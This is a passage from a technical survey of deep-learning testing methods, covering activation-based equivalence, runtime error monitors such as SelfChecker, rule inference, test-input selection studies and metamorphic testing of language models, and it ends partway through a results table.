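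A low surprise score is even weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the training data may contain the same error. If a network learns to call some nines "1" from mislabelled examples like those in Pei and colleagues' experiment, a new nine of that kind will probably have a trace close to those of the mislabelled examples, and so a low score. Adding more examples with the same wrong label would tend to lower the score further.

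## Treating internal states as the behaviour under test

Surprise adequacy compares an input's activations with those of the training data. Testers can also use activations to decide whether two inputs produce the same behaviour. On the internal-state view, they do so only if the network processes them alike, regardless of how similar the inputs are or what labels they get. Processing may count as alike if the inputs activate the same neurons, if their activation traces fall in the same cluster, or, in a network that reads sequences, if they follow the same path through a simplified map of its internal states.

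### Patterns and labels in the toy network

An activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off for an input. In the toy network, p, u and v activate only h1, q activates h1 and h3, and t activates only h2. Two inputs can have the same or different patterns and the same or different labels, so there are four kinds of pair.

| | Same pattern | Different pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Same label** | p and u: both A, only h1 on | p and q: both A, but q also activates h3 |
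| **Different label** | u and v: A and B, only h1 on | p and t: A and B, h1 on for p and h2 for t |

A tester who compares only labels misses the difference between p and q, which comparing patterns would reveal. The reverse is true for u and v, whose difference shows up in the labels but not in the patterns.

Patterns don't capture the second difference because a ReLU network applies the same linear rule to all inputs with the same pattern. The toy network therefore consists of four linear rules.

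| Neurons on | Score A | Score B | The label is A when |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 − x2 | 0.1 | x1 − x2 > 0.1 |
| h1 and h3 | 2·x1 − 1 | 0.1 | x1 > 0.55 |
| h2 | 0 | x2 − x1 + 0.1 | never |
| h2 and h3 | x1 + x2 − 1 | x2 − x1 + 0.1 | x1 > 0.55 |

The boundary x1 − x2 = 0.1 runs through the first region and separates u from v. If both coordinates range from 0 to 1, 19% of that region gets label B and the rest gets A.

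The table also shows that x2 has no effect on q's label whenever h3 is on, which is wrong because the person's rule depends on both coordinates. If A is the right label only when x1 is larger than x2, every A in the last region is a failure, and these failures fill about 40% of that region.

A real network has far too many patterns to list in such a table. In DeepGauge's experiments, nearly every photograph produced its own pattern. The definition is of little use when almost no two inputs count as alike, so testers usually look at only some of the neurons or group similar traces into clusters.

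Clustering takes into account how strongly each neuron is activated, but the tester has to choose how close traces must be to share a cluster. Suppose an input joins a cluster if its trace is within some limit of any trace already there. With a limit of 0.2, u and v share a cluster and p, q and t are each on their own, so p and u no longer count as alike. A limit of 0.69 adds p to the cluster with u and v, and a limit of 0.71 adds q as well. The five inputs therefore show four, three or two behaviours, depending on the limit, and u and v share a cluster in all three cases.

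### DeepTest's equivalence classes

Tian and colleagues relied on a version of the internal-state view when they built DeepTest. Nobody can test a driving network on every possible road image, so they wanted to group images on which the network behaves similarly, called equivalence classes, and test one image from each. They assumed that images with similar neuron coverage belong to the same class.

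The toy network shows why this assumption is too strong. DeepTest counts a neuron as active if its output exceeds 0.2 after scaling relative to its layer. If the tester scales the hidden layer so that its largest output is 1, each of the five inputs has exactly one active neuron: h1 for p, u and v, h3 for q, and h2 for t. Neuron coverage is 33% for each input, so all five would be in one class, even though they have two labels and three patterns.

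Even on a more generous reading, which requires the same neurons to be active and not just the same number, p, u and v would still share a class. A tester who picked p to represent that class would miss the failure on v.

Tian and colleagues found that changes in neuron coverage correlate with changes in steering angle. This gives some support for using coverage to decide where to search, but a correlation can't establish that inputs with similar coverage are interchangeable, as members of an equivalence class must be. DeepTest's reported failures don't depend on that assumption, since the tool finds them by comparing steering angles.

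### Recurrent networks as state machines

A recurrent network reads a sequence one piece at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next:

```
(next state, output) = f(current state, next piece of input)
```

Tian and colleagues handled such networks by unrolling them, treating each step as a separate layer. But longer recordings then produce more layers, and the fiftieth layer may process a vowel in one recording and silence in another. In *DeepCruiser*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) instead proposed building a simplified map of the states, and they developed the idea further in *DeepStellar* a year later.

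To build the map, the tester runs training data through the network and stores every state. Principal component analysis then finds the few directions along which the states vary most. The tester divides each direction into equal intervals, which produces a grid, and treats all states in the same cell as one abstract state. The map also records which moves between cells occur, and how often. Each input then traces a path through the map, and two formulas compare the paths:

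```
state similarity      = cells that both inputs visit / cells that either visits
transition similarity = moves that both inputs make / moves that either makes
```

If one input visits cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order, and another visits 1, 2, 3 and 5, they share three of five cells and two of four moves, so their similarity is 0.6 by cells and 0.5 by moves. Du and colleagues report 0.71 by cells and 0.64 by moves for recordings of "This book is about science" and "This book is about literature". The recordings' paths differ mainly towards the end, where the sentences also differ.

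Both formulas ignore the order of the moves, so they are looser than requiring the same path. For example, comparing the paths 1-2-1-3-1 and 1-3-1-2-1 gives a score of 1 under both.

The size of the grid matters much more. The DeepCruiser team worked with DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, whose state is a list of 2,048 numbers. They altered each of 100 recordings in 100 ways, such as by adding faint noise or changing the volume, while trying to keep the words the same to a listener. They then compared each altered recording with its original, using grids with three directions. The table shows the coarsest and finest grids. Coverage is the share of abstract states visited in training that the initial tests also visited.

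| Intervals per direction | Abstract states | Similarity to the original | Initial coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 553 | At least 0.3 for over 90% of recordings | 26.1% |
| 100 | 263,106 | At most 0.1 for over 85% of recordings | 5.5% |

On the finest grid, most altered recordings appear to share almost nothing with their originals. Du and colleagues see this as greater precision, since the finer grid can distinguish very similar inputs. But a grid that separates nearly all inputs has the same problem as full activation patterns.

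The team also took 100 recordings that DeepSpeech transcribed perfectly and made 10,000 altered versions. Versions with more transcription errors tended to have states less similar to those of their originals. The team calls this a strong correlation, but louder noise would both change the states and make the words harder to recognise. Comparing recordings with the same amount of noise would make the result more convincing.

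DeepStellar used the similarities to detect adversarial examples, and caught 89% for speech recognition and 97% for image classification. *DeepCover* (2024) uses state machines for test coverage and to predict a recurrent network's errors while it is running.

### An alarm when layers disagree with the answer

*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) presents SelfChecker, a tool that uses a network's internal states to decide whether to trust an individual answer. It builds on an earlier finding that a network can reach the right answer in a middle layer and then change it to a wrong one.

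SelfChecker first runs the training data through the network. For every layer and class, it estimates the density of that class's traces using kernel density estimation, as the likelihood version of surprise adequacy does. For a new input, it picks the class with the highest density at the input's trace in each layer, and raises an alarm if most of these classes differ from the network's label. In one example, the network labelled a handwritten 6 as 1, but the classes picked for its three layers were 1, 6 and 6, so SelfChecker raised an alarm. For a correctly labelled 3, the classes were 3, 3 and 2, so it raised no alarm.

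Some layers give misleading votes, so SelfChecker chooses a set of layers for each predicted class. It tries every combination on validation images, which are labelled images that the developers kept out of training, and keeps the combination with the highest F1 score:

```
F1 = 2 · errors caught / (2 · errors caught + errors missed + false alarms)
```

A 20-layer network has over a million possible combinations of layers. SelfChecker then takes a second vote with other layers, which can cancel an alarm or raise a new one. On a 20-layer classifier of clothing images, the second vote reduced false alarms from 323 to 91, and SelfChecker still caught 376 of the 726 errors, down from 402.

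Xiao and colleagues compared SelfChecker with three other tools on ten combinations of network and image collection. The table gives the averages, with false alarms as a share of the network's correct answers.

| Tool | What it examines | Errors caught | False alarms | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | Trace densities in selected layers | 60.6% | 2.0% | 35 ms |
| Dissector | Extra classifiers attached to internal layers | 60.1% | 7.7% | 50 ms |
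| ConfidNet | A second network's estimate of confidence | 54.3% | 4.0% | 1 ms |
| SelfOracle | How well an autoencoder rebuilds the input | 10.7% | 5.3% | 1 ms |

Dissector, a tool from 2020, is the closest to SelfChecker. It trains a small classifier on the output of each of several internal layers and checks whether their predictions support the final answer. It caught nearly as many errors as SelfChecker but raised almost four times as many false alarms. Xiao and colleagues say that its extra classifiers take a lot of manual work, and that they had to choose the alarm threshold themselves because Dissector doesn't supply one. SelfOracle did badly partly because its designers built it for driving videos.

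Xiao and colleagues did not compare SelfChecker with the obvious alternative of raising an alarm whenever the network's own confidence is low. They reject confidence as unreliable because 75% of one CIFAR-10 classifier's wrong answers had a confidence above 70%. But if nearly all of its right answers had a confidence above 99%, a higher threshold could still separate them from the wrong ones. SelfChecker did better than three other tools, but the results don't show that a tester needs internal states to match its performance.

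Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when errors are rare. On the Chauffeur driving network, SelfChecker caught 114 of 122 errors with a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. That rate amounts to about 376 false alarms, so more than three-quarters of all its alarms were wrong.

SelfChecker can also suggest a different label when it raises an alarm. Following its suggestions raised accuracy by an average of 0.14 percentage points on the ten-class datasets but lowered it by about 0.65 points on CIFAR-100. The layers are evidently more useful for detecting possible errors than for correcting them.

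Independent evidence is less encouraging. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the results of SelfChecker and DeepInfer, a tool that works backwards from an acceptable output to conditions on the input. Both tools were hard to run on the original data and harder to run on other data, and the published code calculated the same measures in different ways. After repairing the tools, the team compared them with Prophecy, which two of its members had helped to develop. DeepInfer generally did best, while SelfChecker seemed to use the most computing resources. DeepInfer analyses the network's weights but checks only the input once it is running, so its success doesn't support the idea that a monitor needs to examine activations.

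### Rules inferred from activation patterns

Prophecy looks for patterns that predict the network's output. The idea comes from *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which defines a decision pattern as a list of some neurons that must be on and others that must be off. All other neurons can do anything. A pattern σ becomes a rule if every input that matches it has some property P:

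```
for every input x:  if x's activations match σ, then P holds for the output
```

P might be "the label is B". In the toy network, every input with h2 on and h3 off gets label B, because score A is zero and score B is above 0.1. The pattern is also minimal, meaning that dropping either condition breaks the rule. Input (0.6, 0.9) has h2 on and input p has h3 off, but both get label A.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a newer version of the tool that also allows rules with thresholds, such as "h1 is above 0.1". The tool collects the activations of one layer for many inputs and trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about single neurons, to predict the property. A route through the tree becomes a rule if all the inputs that follow it have the same answer.

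Rules that fit the data can still be wrong. If the tester has only p, q, t and u, the data supports the rule that any input with h1 on gets label A, but v has h1 on and doesn't get label A. A decision tree that allows thresholds would also mislabel v if it put the threshold at 0.05, halfway between t's value of 0 and q's value of 0.1, because h1 is 0.08 for v. The correct threshold is 0.1.

Prophecy therefore tests its rules on new data, and can also try to prove them. The table shows three rules for a digit classifier. Precision is the share of inputs matching the rule that have a correct prediction, and recall is the share of inputs with the property that match the rule.

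| Prediction | Activations used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network correctly answers 2 | On or off, in a layer of 32 neurons | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| Network correctly answers 5 | Thresholds, in a layer of 10 neurons | 100% | 78.2% |
| Network makes an error | Thresholds, in the layer of 32 neurons | 80% | 30% |

The rule for 5 is less informative than it looks because it nearly restates how the network chooses its label. The layer of ten neurons is the network's last, with one neuron per digit. The rule requires a high value for the 5 neuron and places upper limits on the others. The rules for the hidden layer reveal more about the processing, but each covers far fewer inputs.

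To prove a rule, Prophecy uses a solver to search for an input that matches the pattern but gets a different label. The search covers only the range of pixel values and activations seen in the training images that match the rule. For the digit 5, the solver took 15 seconds to prove that no such input exists. For the digit 2, it ruled out six of the nine other labels and ran out of time on the other three. When a proof fails, Prophecy narrows the range and tries again, if necessary until only a single training image is left. The proof always succeeds for a single image, but it doesn't cover any other image. The 2019 paper already warned that formal proof may not be feasible for large networks.

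A proof also doesn't show that the labels are right. In the toy network, suppose h2 is on but no higher than 0.3, and h3 is at least 0.5. Score A is then at least 0.5 and score B is at most 0.4, so the network must label the input A. If A is right only when x1 is larger than x2, the network mislabels every input this proven rule covers, including (0.6, 0.9).

Prophecy can also learn from labelled examples of right and wrong answers, then mark new answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on CLIP, a much larger network that matches images with captions. They used 400 images of cars and trucks that CLIP classified correctly and 97 that it misclassified, with 263,168 activations for each image.

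| Prediction | Precision in training | Precision in testing | Recall in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP is right | 100% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| CLIP is wrong | 100% | 36.4% | 8.2% |

Gopinath and colleagues think these rules show potential. However, their percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 test images correctly and 49 incorrectly, an accuracy of 67.1%. Predicting "right" for every image would have been as precise as the first rule. The second rule matched 11 images, four of them errors, which is about what picking 11 images at random would give. With hundreds of thousands of activations and only 348 training images, a decision tree can easily find neurons that separate correct classifications from errors by coincidence.

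The patterns may be more useful for breaking up a proof. To show that all inputs of one kind produce a certain output, a tester can choose a pattern in a middle layer, prove that the inputs always produce the pattern, and then prove that the pattern always produces the output. Each of these two proofs covers only part of the network. Gopinath and colleagues suggest this for safety-critical networks such as ACAS Xu, which helps aircraft avoid collisions.

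### Coverage of linked features

Rules cover the patterns that predict a chosen output, but a tester may want to know whether the tests exercise the network's internal features more broadly. *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction* (Alshareef, 2023) extracts a few features from each of several layers and divides each feature's range into intervals. Input distribution coverage is similar, but it takes its features from a separate autoencoder instead of the network under test.

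A Bayesian network then links the features through probability tables, which show how likely each interval of a feature is, given the intervals of the features in the preceding layer. If a feature depends on three others with five intervals each, its table needs 125 rows. These probabilities let the tester detect unusual combinations of features as well as unusual values of a single feature.

Alshareef gives each feature a weight based on how much the probabilities change when she alters that feature. In a simplified example, tests reach four of five intervals for a feature with a weight of 0.7, and two of five for a feature with a weight of 0.3. Unweighted coverage is then 60%, and weighted coverage is 68%.

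In her experiments, the Bayesian network's predictions approximated the original network's labels reasonably well, and changes in its probabilities revealed when the input data had shifted. Weighted coverage was higher than unweighted coverage, and the search still found adversarial examples effectively. The two measures count different things, so the higher percentage is not an advantage in itself. Detecting shifted data seems more useful, because it doesn't depend on how the tester interprets a coverage score.

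### Objections to the internal-state view

Critics can point out that whether two internal states count as alike depends on choices unrelated to the network's task, such as DeepCruiser's grid and the scale of h3. The harmless rescaling that raised NLC's score also doubles the distance between the traces of q and u, from 0.70 to 1.40. On/off patterns don't change under this rescaling, but they ignore how strongly each neuron is activated.

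Defenders can reply that evidence can guide these choices. For a 16-layer classifier of clothing images that made 625 errors, SelfChecker's selected layers caught 317 errors with 329 false alarms, before the second vote. Using all the layers caught 209 with 230 false alarms, and using randomly chosen layers caught 280 with 482. *Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) likewise refines its map of a recurrent network's states step by step to measure robustness, instead of fixing the grid in advance. These are good answers for a tester with a specific purpose, but they weaken the claim that internal states are a separate kind of behaviour, because SelfChecker chooses its layers by checking which ones best predict wrong labels.

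One neuron can also respond to several unrelated features, so two photographs might activate it for different reasons and a tester would wrongly treat them as alike. Looking at combinations of neurons should help. Principal component analysis does this, but the directions of greatest variation that it finds may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Prophecy can instead look for rules that predict features people have named, but someone has to label those features. Gopinath and colleagues also note that methods linking activations to concepts usually need a separate step to show that the activations affect the output.

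There is also no standard for a correct internal state. SelfChecker uses agreement between layers as a substitute, but later layers are supposed to improve on earlier ones, so layers can disagree even when the final answer is right. Before the second vote, the alarm for the 20-layer clothing classifier sounded on 402 wrong answers and 323 right ones. Those were 55% of all wrong answers and 3% of all right ones, so disagreement is useful evidence of an error, but it accompanies too many right answers to define one.

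Finally, a tester needs labels to find out whether any of these alarms work. SelfChecker uses labelled training images to estimate its densities and 10,000 labelled validation images to choose its layers. Xiao and colleagues found that its suggested labels helped only when each class had more than about 200 validation images, and CIFAR-100 had only 100. Developers need these labels only to set up the monitor, which then runs without them. But Pinconschi and colleagues point out that such monitors apply mainly to inputs that resemble the training data. Xiao and colleagues found that adding slight noise to the test images changed SelfChecker's performance little, but this is a mild test of that limit.

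If conditions change more than that, a tester has to label new inputs to find out whether the alarms are still reliable. These need to include inputs that raised no alarm, because labelling only those that did would reveal the false alarms but none of the missed errors. Even with its second vote, SelfChecker missed 350 of the clothing classifier's 726 errors.

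## Choosing which inputs to label

Unlabelled inputs are usually plentiful. A company can record road images all day, but someone has to look at each image to label it. Hu, Guo and colleagues point out in *Test Optimization in DNN Testing* that labelling takes time, money and expert knowledge, and that developers who collect new data every day have to do it repeatedly. A tester therefore sets a budget, such as 100 labels, and has to decide which inputs to label.

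The best inputs to label depend on what the labels are for. Suppose a network misclassifies 500 of 10,000 unlabelled images, but nobody knows which 500.

| Aim | Ideal choice of 100 images |
|---|---|
| Find failures | 100 images that the network gets wrong |
| Estimate accuracy | 95 images that it gets right and 5 that it gets wrong, as in the whole collection |
| Improve the network by retraining | The 100 images that raise its accuracy most once it has trained on them |

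The ideal set for finding failures would contain only images that the network gets wrong, so it would be useless for estimating accuracy. For retraining, the ideal set might also include images that the network already gets right.

Hu and colleagues surveyed 90 papers on these aims and on choosing the best of several networks. They warn about one common measure of success, the share of all failures that a method finds. Even a perfect method could find only 100 of the 500 failures in the example, so it would score 20%.

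### Scoring inputs by confidence

The simplest way to look for failures is to label the inputs on which the network is least confident. DeepGini, a 2020 method, and entropy, an older measure, both calculate a score from the network's class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

```
DeepGini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)
entropy  = −(p₁ · log p₁ + p₂ · log p₂ + …)
```

For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, DeepGini is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, the highest possible value with two classes. For 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The corresponding entropies are 0.69 and 0.33. The tester ranks the inputs by score and labels those at the top.

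DeepGini and entropy always rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are more. For example, DeepGini gives a higher score to (0.5, 0.5, 0) than to (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), while entropy scores the second higher because it gives more weight to the two small probabilities.

Neither formula includes the true label, so both give low scores to confident errors. If A is the right label only when x1 is larger than x2, the toy network misclassifies (0.99, 1) as A. It gives A a probability of 0.71, so DeepGini is 0.41. The network classifies u and p correctly, but they score higher, at 0.50 and 0.44, so a tester would label both before reaching the failure. Surprise adequacy doesn't help here either. With p, q and t as training data, the distance version gives the failure a lower score (0.29) than u (0.60).

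Confident errors also occur in full-size networks, including the CIFAR-10 classifier that led Xiao and colleagues to reject confidence as a warning sign.

### A comparison of 15 methods

In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared random choice with 14 methods that use a network's outputs, inputs or activations. They tested the methods on 13 networks that classify handwritten digits, judge film reviews as positive or negative, detect malicious Android apps, or steer a car.

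Some test sets were ordinary, and others had one of five kinds of shift:

| Shift | Example |
|---|---|
| Corrupted | Images with added blur or noise |
| Adversarial | Inputs that someone has altered to fool the network |
| Temporal | Apps from 2018 or 2019, after training on apps from 2017 |
| Natural | Similar data from a different collection |
| Label | Film reviews that are 80% positive |

The team combined networks and test sets into 30 settings. Ten methods ran in all 30, and the five that need a classifier ran in only 22. Each method chose 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs per setting, which gives 10 × 4 × 30 + 5 × 4 × 22 = 1,640 scenarios. This is much more variety than in most earlier studies, but the networks are small, with at most about 19 million weights and biases.

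The table shows averages for seven of the methods over the 22 settings with classifiers. Some of these averages were calculated from the results for each setting. The average budget was 125 inputs.

| Method | What it scores | Failures among the chosen inputs | Error in estimated accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise, distance version | Activations and predicted label | 105.1 | 73.1 |
| DeepGini | Class probabilities | 59.1 | 35.9 |
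| Entropy | Class probabilities | 58.6 | 35.5 |
| Surprise, likelihood version | Activations and predicted label | about 16 | 7.8 |
| Geometric diversity | Input features | 15.8 | 2.2 |
| Random choice | Nothing | 15.6 | 2.0 |
| Neuron coverage | Activations | 8.6 | 13.8 |

### Finding failures

The distance version of surprise adequacy was in the top statistical group in 21 of the 22 settings, and it ranked first at every budget. Zhang and colleagues think this is because it compares an input's distance from its own class with its distance to other classes, so it can find inputs near a decision boundary. Using activations doesn't explain the result by itself, because the likelihood version also uses them and did about as well as random choice. Choosing inputs for high neuron coverage found fewer failures than random choice.

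The distance version's results are so good that they need independent confirmation. On the four ordinary film-review settings, where the networks were 85% to 88% accurate, about 96% of the reviews it chose were failures. There are only two classes, so reversing the network's answer on those reviews would have been right about 96% of the time. It would be remarkable if a score calculated without the true labels contained so much information about them that the network's own output lacked. DeepGini's rate of 51% is much easier to explain, because it chooses reviews with probabilities near 0.5, and a network with accurate probabilities should get about half of those wrong.

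Neuron coverage did best for the steering networks, which have no class probabilities. It found 66.1 failures on average, compared with 45.3 for the likelihood version of surprise and 38.3 for random choice. The team counted a steering angle as a failure if it differed from the correct one by more than a threshold, and averaged the counts over 11 thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees. At a threshold of 0, practically every answer is a failure, which adds about 11 to every method's average, so neuron coverage's relative lead is larger than the totals suggest. However, the result comes from only four networks and one main dataset.

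Zhang and colleagues also measured how long each method took to choose 200 inputs. The table gives the total time in seconds, across all settings, for each kind of data.

| Method | Digits (7 settings) | Android apps (7) | Film reviews (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| DeepGini | 25 | 54 | 76 |
| Neuron coverage | 16 | 41 | 63 |
| Surprise, distance version | 975 | 311 | 505 |
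| Multisection coverage | 2,561 | 9,574 | 939 |

The team recommends DeepGini and entropy only when time is short, since they are about ten times as fast as the distance version but find only about half as many failures. The speed advantage matters less than it sounds, because the distance version took only 44 to 139 seconds per setting, probably less time than a person would need to label 200 film reviews. Its running time could become a problem with much larger networks and training sets.

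### Estimating accuracy

Choosing inputs at random gave the most accurate estimates of classifiers' accuracy, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. This works because a random sample tends to have the same mix of right and wrong answers as the whole collection. If the true accuracy is 90%, the standard error of an estimate from 100 random inputs is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Labeling four times as many inputs halves this error.

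Methods designed to find failures gave poor estimates because they select a disproportionate number of failing inputs. With the distance-based version of surprise, the estimate was off by 73 points on average.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that testers should choose diverse inputs to estimate accuracy, and they count random choice among the methods that encourage diversity. But random choice doesn't favour diverse inputs, and its estimates were slightly more accurate on average than those of the two methods that do, geometric diversity and a related measure of how widely the input features spread. The diversity methods did better in one film-review setting with 500 to 1,000 labels, where the estimates from geometric diversity were off by 0.4 points and those from random choice by 1.3. This result is promising but comes from a single network.

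Four of the methods were designed specifically to estimate accuracy, and none beat random choice on average for classifiers. DeepEST was the worst of them, with an average error of 22.7 points. It deliberately favours inputs that the network is likely to get wrong, so its results need a correction that the comparison appears to have left out.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs look risky. A tester labels 50 of the risky inputs and finds 20 failures, then labels 50 of the other 900 and finds one. Counting all the labels equally gives an accuracy of 79%. But each risky input in the sample represents two inputs, and each of the others represents 18. The estimated number of failures is 20 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 58, which gives an accuracy of 94.2%.

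The published figures for DeepEST match the uncorrected calculation. The smallest digit classifier failed on 30% of the inputs DeepEST chose, compared with 5% of the whole test set. That 25-point difference is close to the reported error of 25.6. The published figures therefore show the error from treating DeepEST's choices as a random sample, and they may greatly understate how well a corrected estimate would do.

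### Picking data for retraining

The distance version of surprise found the most failures, but it was the worst method for choosing inputs to retrain on. Retraining on the inputs it chose lowered the classifiers' accuracy by an average of 0.28 percentage points. The largest fall was 27.9 points, for a network tested on Android apps from 2019. The network had misclassified every app the method chose, and the team retrained it on those apps alone, so it may have lost much of what it had learned about ordinary apps.

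The best averages for classifiers were 4.37 points for multisection coverage, 4.31 for geometric diversity and 4.15 for PACE, which groups the inputs into clusters and picks representatives from each. PACE was in the top statistical group in eight settings, multisection coverage in two and geometric diversity in one. Zhang and colleagues recommend PACE for general use, partly because it is far faster than multisection coverage.

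These differences are probably too small to rank the leading methods. In one Android setting, DeepGini and entropy found the same number of failures and had the same error in estimated accuracy. The two methods rank inputs in the same order when there are only two classes, so they almost certainly chose the same apps. Yet retraining raised accuracy by 5.71 points for DeepGini and 3.45 for entropy. This gap of more than two points suggests that chance in the retraining can easily outweigh the difference between methods in a single setting.

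The averages also depend heavily on one setting. About 39% of multisection coverage's total gain came from digits with adversarial examples, where it raised accuracy by 37 points. On ordinary test sets, retraining usually changed accuracy only slightly and sometimes reduced it.

The budget mattered more for retraining than for the other aims. The method based on the spread of input features had the smallest gain with 50 labels (0.89 points) but the largest with 200 (4.76 points). DeepGini, entropy and the neuron coverage measures all ranked lower as the budget grew.

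A tester must also decide whether to retrain on the new inputs alone or combine them with the original training data. For Android apps, using only the new inputs was better in 25 of 28 cases. For steering, the combined data did better by about 2 points on average, but this advantage came entirely from the adversarial setting. In the other seven steering settings, the average gain was about 0.8 points with the new inputs alone and 0.3 with the combined data.

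### Clusters as a substitute for faults

Ten failures with different causes are more useful to a developer than a hundred with the same cause, so Zhang and colleagues also group the failures into clusters and treat each cluster as one fault. They use a separate network to extract features from each failed input, compress the features to a shorter list, and run DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in crowded regions and leaves out isolated points.

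The number of clusters can change the choice of method. The table shows the film-review setting with 500 to 1,000 labels. DAT chooses uncertain inputs from those that resemble the training data and random inputs from the rest.

| Method | Failures found | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, distance version | 610 | 2.7 |
| DeepGini | 356 | 2.3 |
| DAT | 193 | 16.7 |
| Random choice | 109 | 2.8 |

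If the clusters really are faults, DAT is by far the most useful of these methods, although it finds less than a third as many failures as distance-based surprise.

To check whether each cluster represents a distinct fault, the team retrained networks on 85% of the inputs in one cluster. Accuracy on the remaining 15% rose by an average of 67% to 87%, depending on the dataset, and accuracy on other clusters rose by 16% to 32%. The team concludes that the clusters do represent distinct faults. But training on any group of similar inputs should help most with other inputs like them, whether or not their failures have the same cause.

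The toy network shows how clusters and faults can differ. If A is the right label whenever x1 is larger than x2, the network fails on all three of these inputs:

| Input | Network's label | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.01) | B | The constant 0.1 in score B |
| (0.50, 0.45) | B | The constant 0.1 in score B |
| (0.56, 0.60) | A | h3 |

The second and third inputs are only 0.16 apart, so clustering by similarity would probably group them, even though their failures have different causes. The first and second fail for the same reason but are 0.63 apart. Clustering is therefore better at finding failed inputs that look alike than at finding failures that one repair would fix. DBSCAN can also miss a fault that causes only one failure, because it leaves isolated points out of its clusters.

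The counts are unreliable too. In another film-review setting, DeepGini and entropy almost certainly chose the same reviews, but the average number of clusters was 2.75 for one and 4.0 for the other. Some published counts are impossible. In one Android setting, random choice averages 0.25 failures but 4.25 clusters, and one steering result is a negative number of clusters.

### Use in practice

Developers seem to use few of these methods. In interviews by You and colleagues, people who work with neural networks in industry reported obstacles, which Kao and colleagues summarise. The tools work in different ways, are hard to adopt and fit poorly with other software, and some methods have no public code.

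In *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems*, Ali, Riganelli and Mariani (2024) examined 300 popular open-source deep learning projects on GitHub. They found tests in 232 (77%), but only 128 had tests aimed at the model itself. They identified tests largely from file names and keywords, so they may have missed some. Sixty-nine projects displayed coverage reports, and two-thirds of those showed at least 80% coverage. But these reports measure code coverage, which almost any input can push to 100% in a neural network.

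*An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2024) examines the test files of 11 open-source projects. The most common strategies included negative testing, statistical testing and oracle approximation, which accepts any result within a small distance of the expected value, for example by comparing two numbers only to a set number of decimal places. These strategies are mostly adapted from ordinary software testing. Eleven projects are too few to represent the whole field, and neither study covers what companies do in private.

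ADEPT, a tool by Kao and colleagues, removes some of the practical obstacles. With one command, a tester can run neuron coverage and four of its variants, both original versions of surprise adequacy, input distribution coverage, two kinds of mutation testing, or a measure of how well the tests cover the network's decision boundaries. ADEPT also stores intermediate results, such as activation traces, so the tester doesn't have to recalculate them.

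However, ADEPT works only with networks built in the Keras framework. Ali and colleagues found 24,800 Python projects on GitHub that used Keras and 64,000 that used PyTorch, a rival framework. ADEPT's default settings make it easier to use, but thresholds and layers can change these scores considerably, so the defaults may not suit a particular network. A shared interface also doesn't help a tester decide which measure to trust.

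*Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, introduces white-box testing of neural networks, which examines their internal workings. It lists neuron coverage along with threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer coverage, and includes a separate section on how effective such measures are.

The newer *Overview of testing AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives requirements and guidance for applying general software testing standards to AI. Its table of contents lists a section on "specialist test coverage measures" but doesn't mention neuron coverage. It takes a risk-based approach, in which testers first identify what could go wrong with a system and then choose techniques to address those risks.

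## Applying these methods to language models

A language model answers in free text, so a tester has no class label to check for changes. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts its answer one token at a time. Two answers can use different words and both be right, or differ by a single word that makes one of them wrong.

Closeness between inputs is also harder to define. "Can I take this drug with alcohol?" and "Can I take this drug without alcohol?" differ by three letters but may need opposite answers. "How tall is Mount Everest?" and "What is the height of the world's highest mountain?" share only one word but need the same answer. A limit on the number of changed letters would therefore pair the wrong questions, just as pixel distance can pair a 1 with a 7.

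### Paraphrase tests

Metamorphic testing is the easiest of these methods to apply to language models, because the tester only needs to know how two answers should relate. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of replacing a word with a synonym, which should not change whether a model classifies a text as positive or negative.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and tried 36 of them on Llama 3, Hermes 2 and a November 2023 version of GPT-4, in about 560,000 tests. The models answered questions about a passage, judged whether one sentence follows from another, rated sentiment, or identified how two people or things are related. The team altered the inputs, for example by misspelling words, adding an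 irrelevant sentence or paraphrasing, and compared the answers.

In one test, GPT-4 had to determine whether a description of a man implied that he was performing. It correctly answered "neutral", since he could have been playing at home, but changed its answer to "entailment" when given a paraphrase.

On average, 18% of the tests failed, ranging from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. The failure rate varied far more by the relation tested than by model, from 0% to 80%. It was highest for the relation that swaps two entities and expects the relationship between them to reverse, for example from "parent of" to "child of".

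The datasets included correct answers, so the team could also see what the tests missed. The figures are easiest to interpret for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which has only three possible answers.

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test passes | 59% | 23% |
| Test fails | 13% | 6% |

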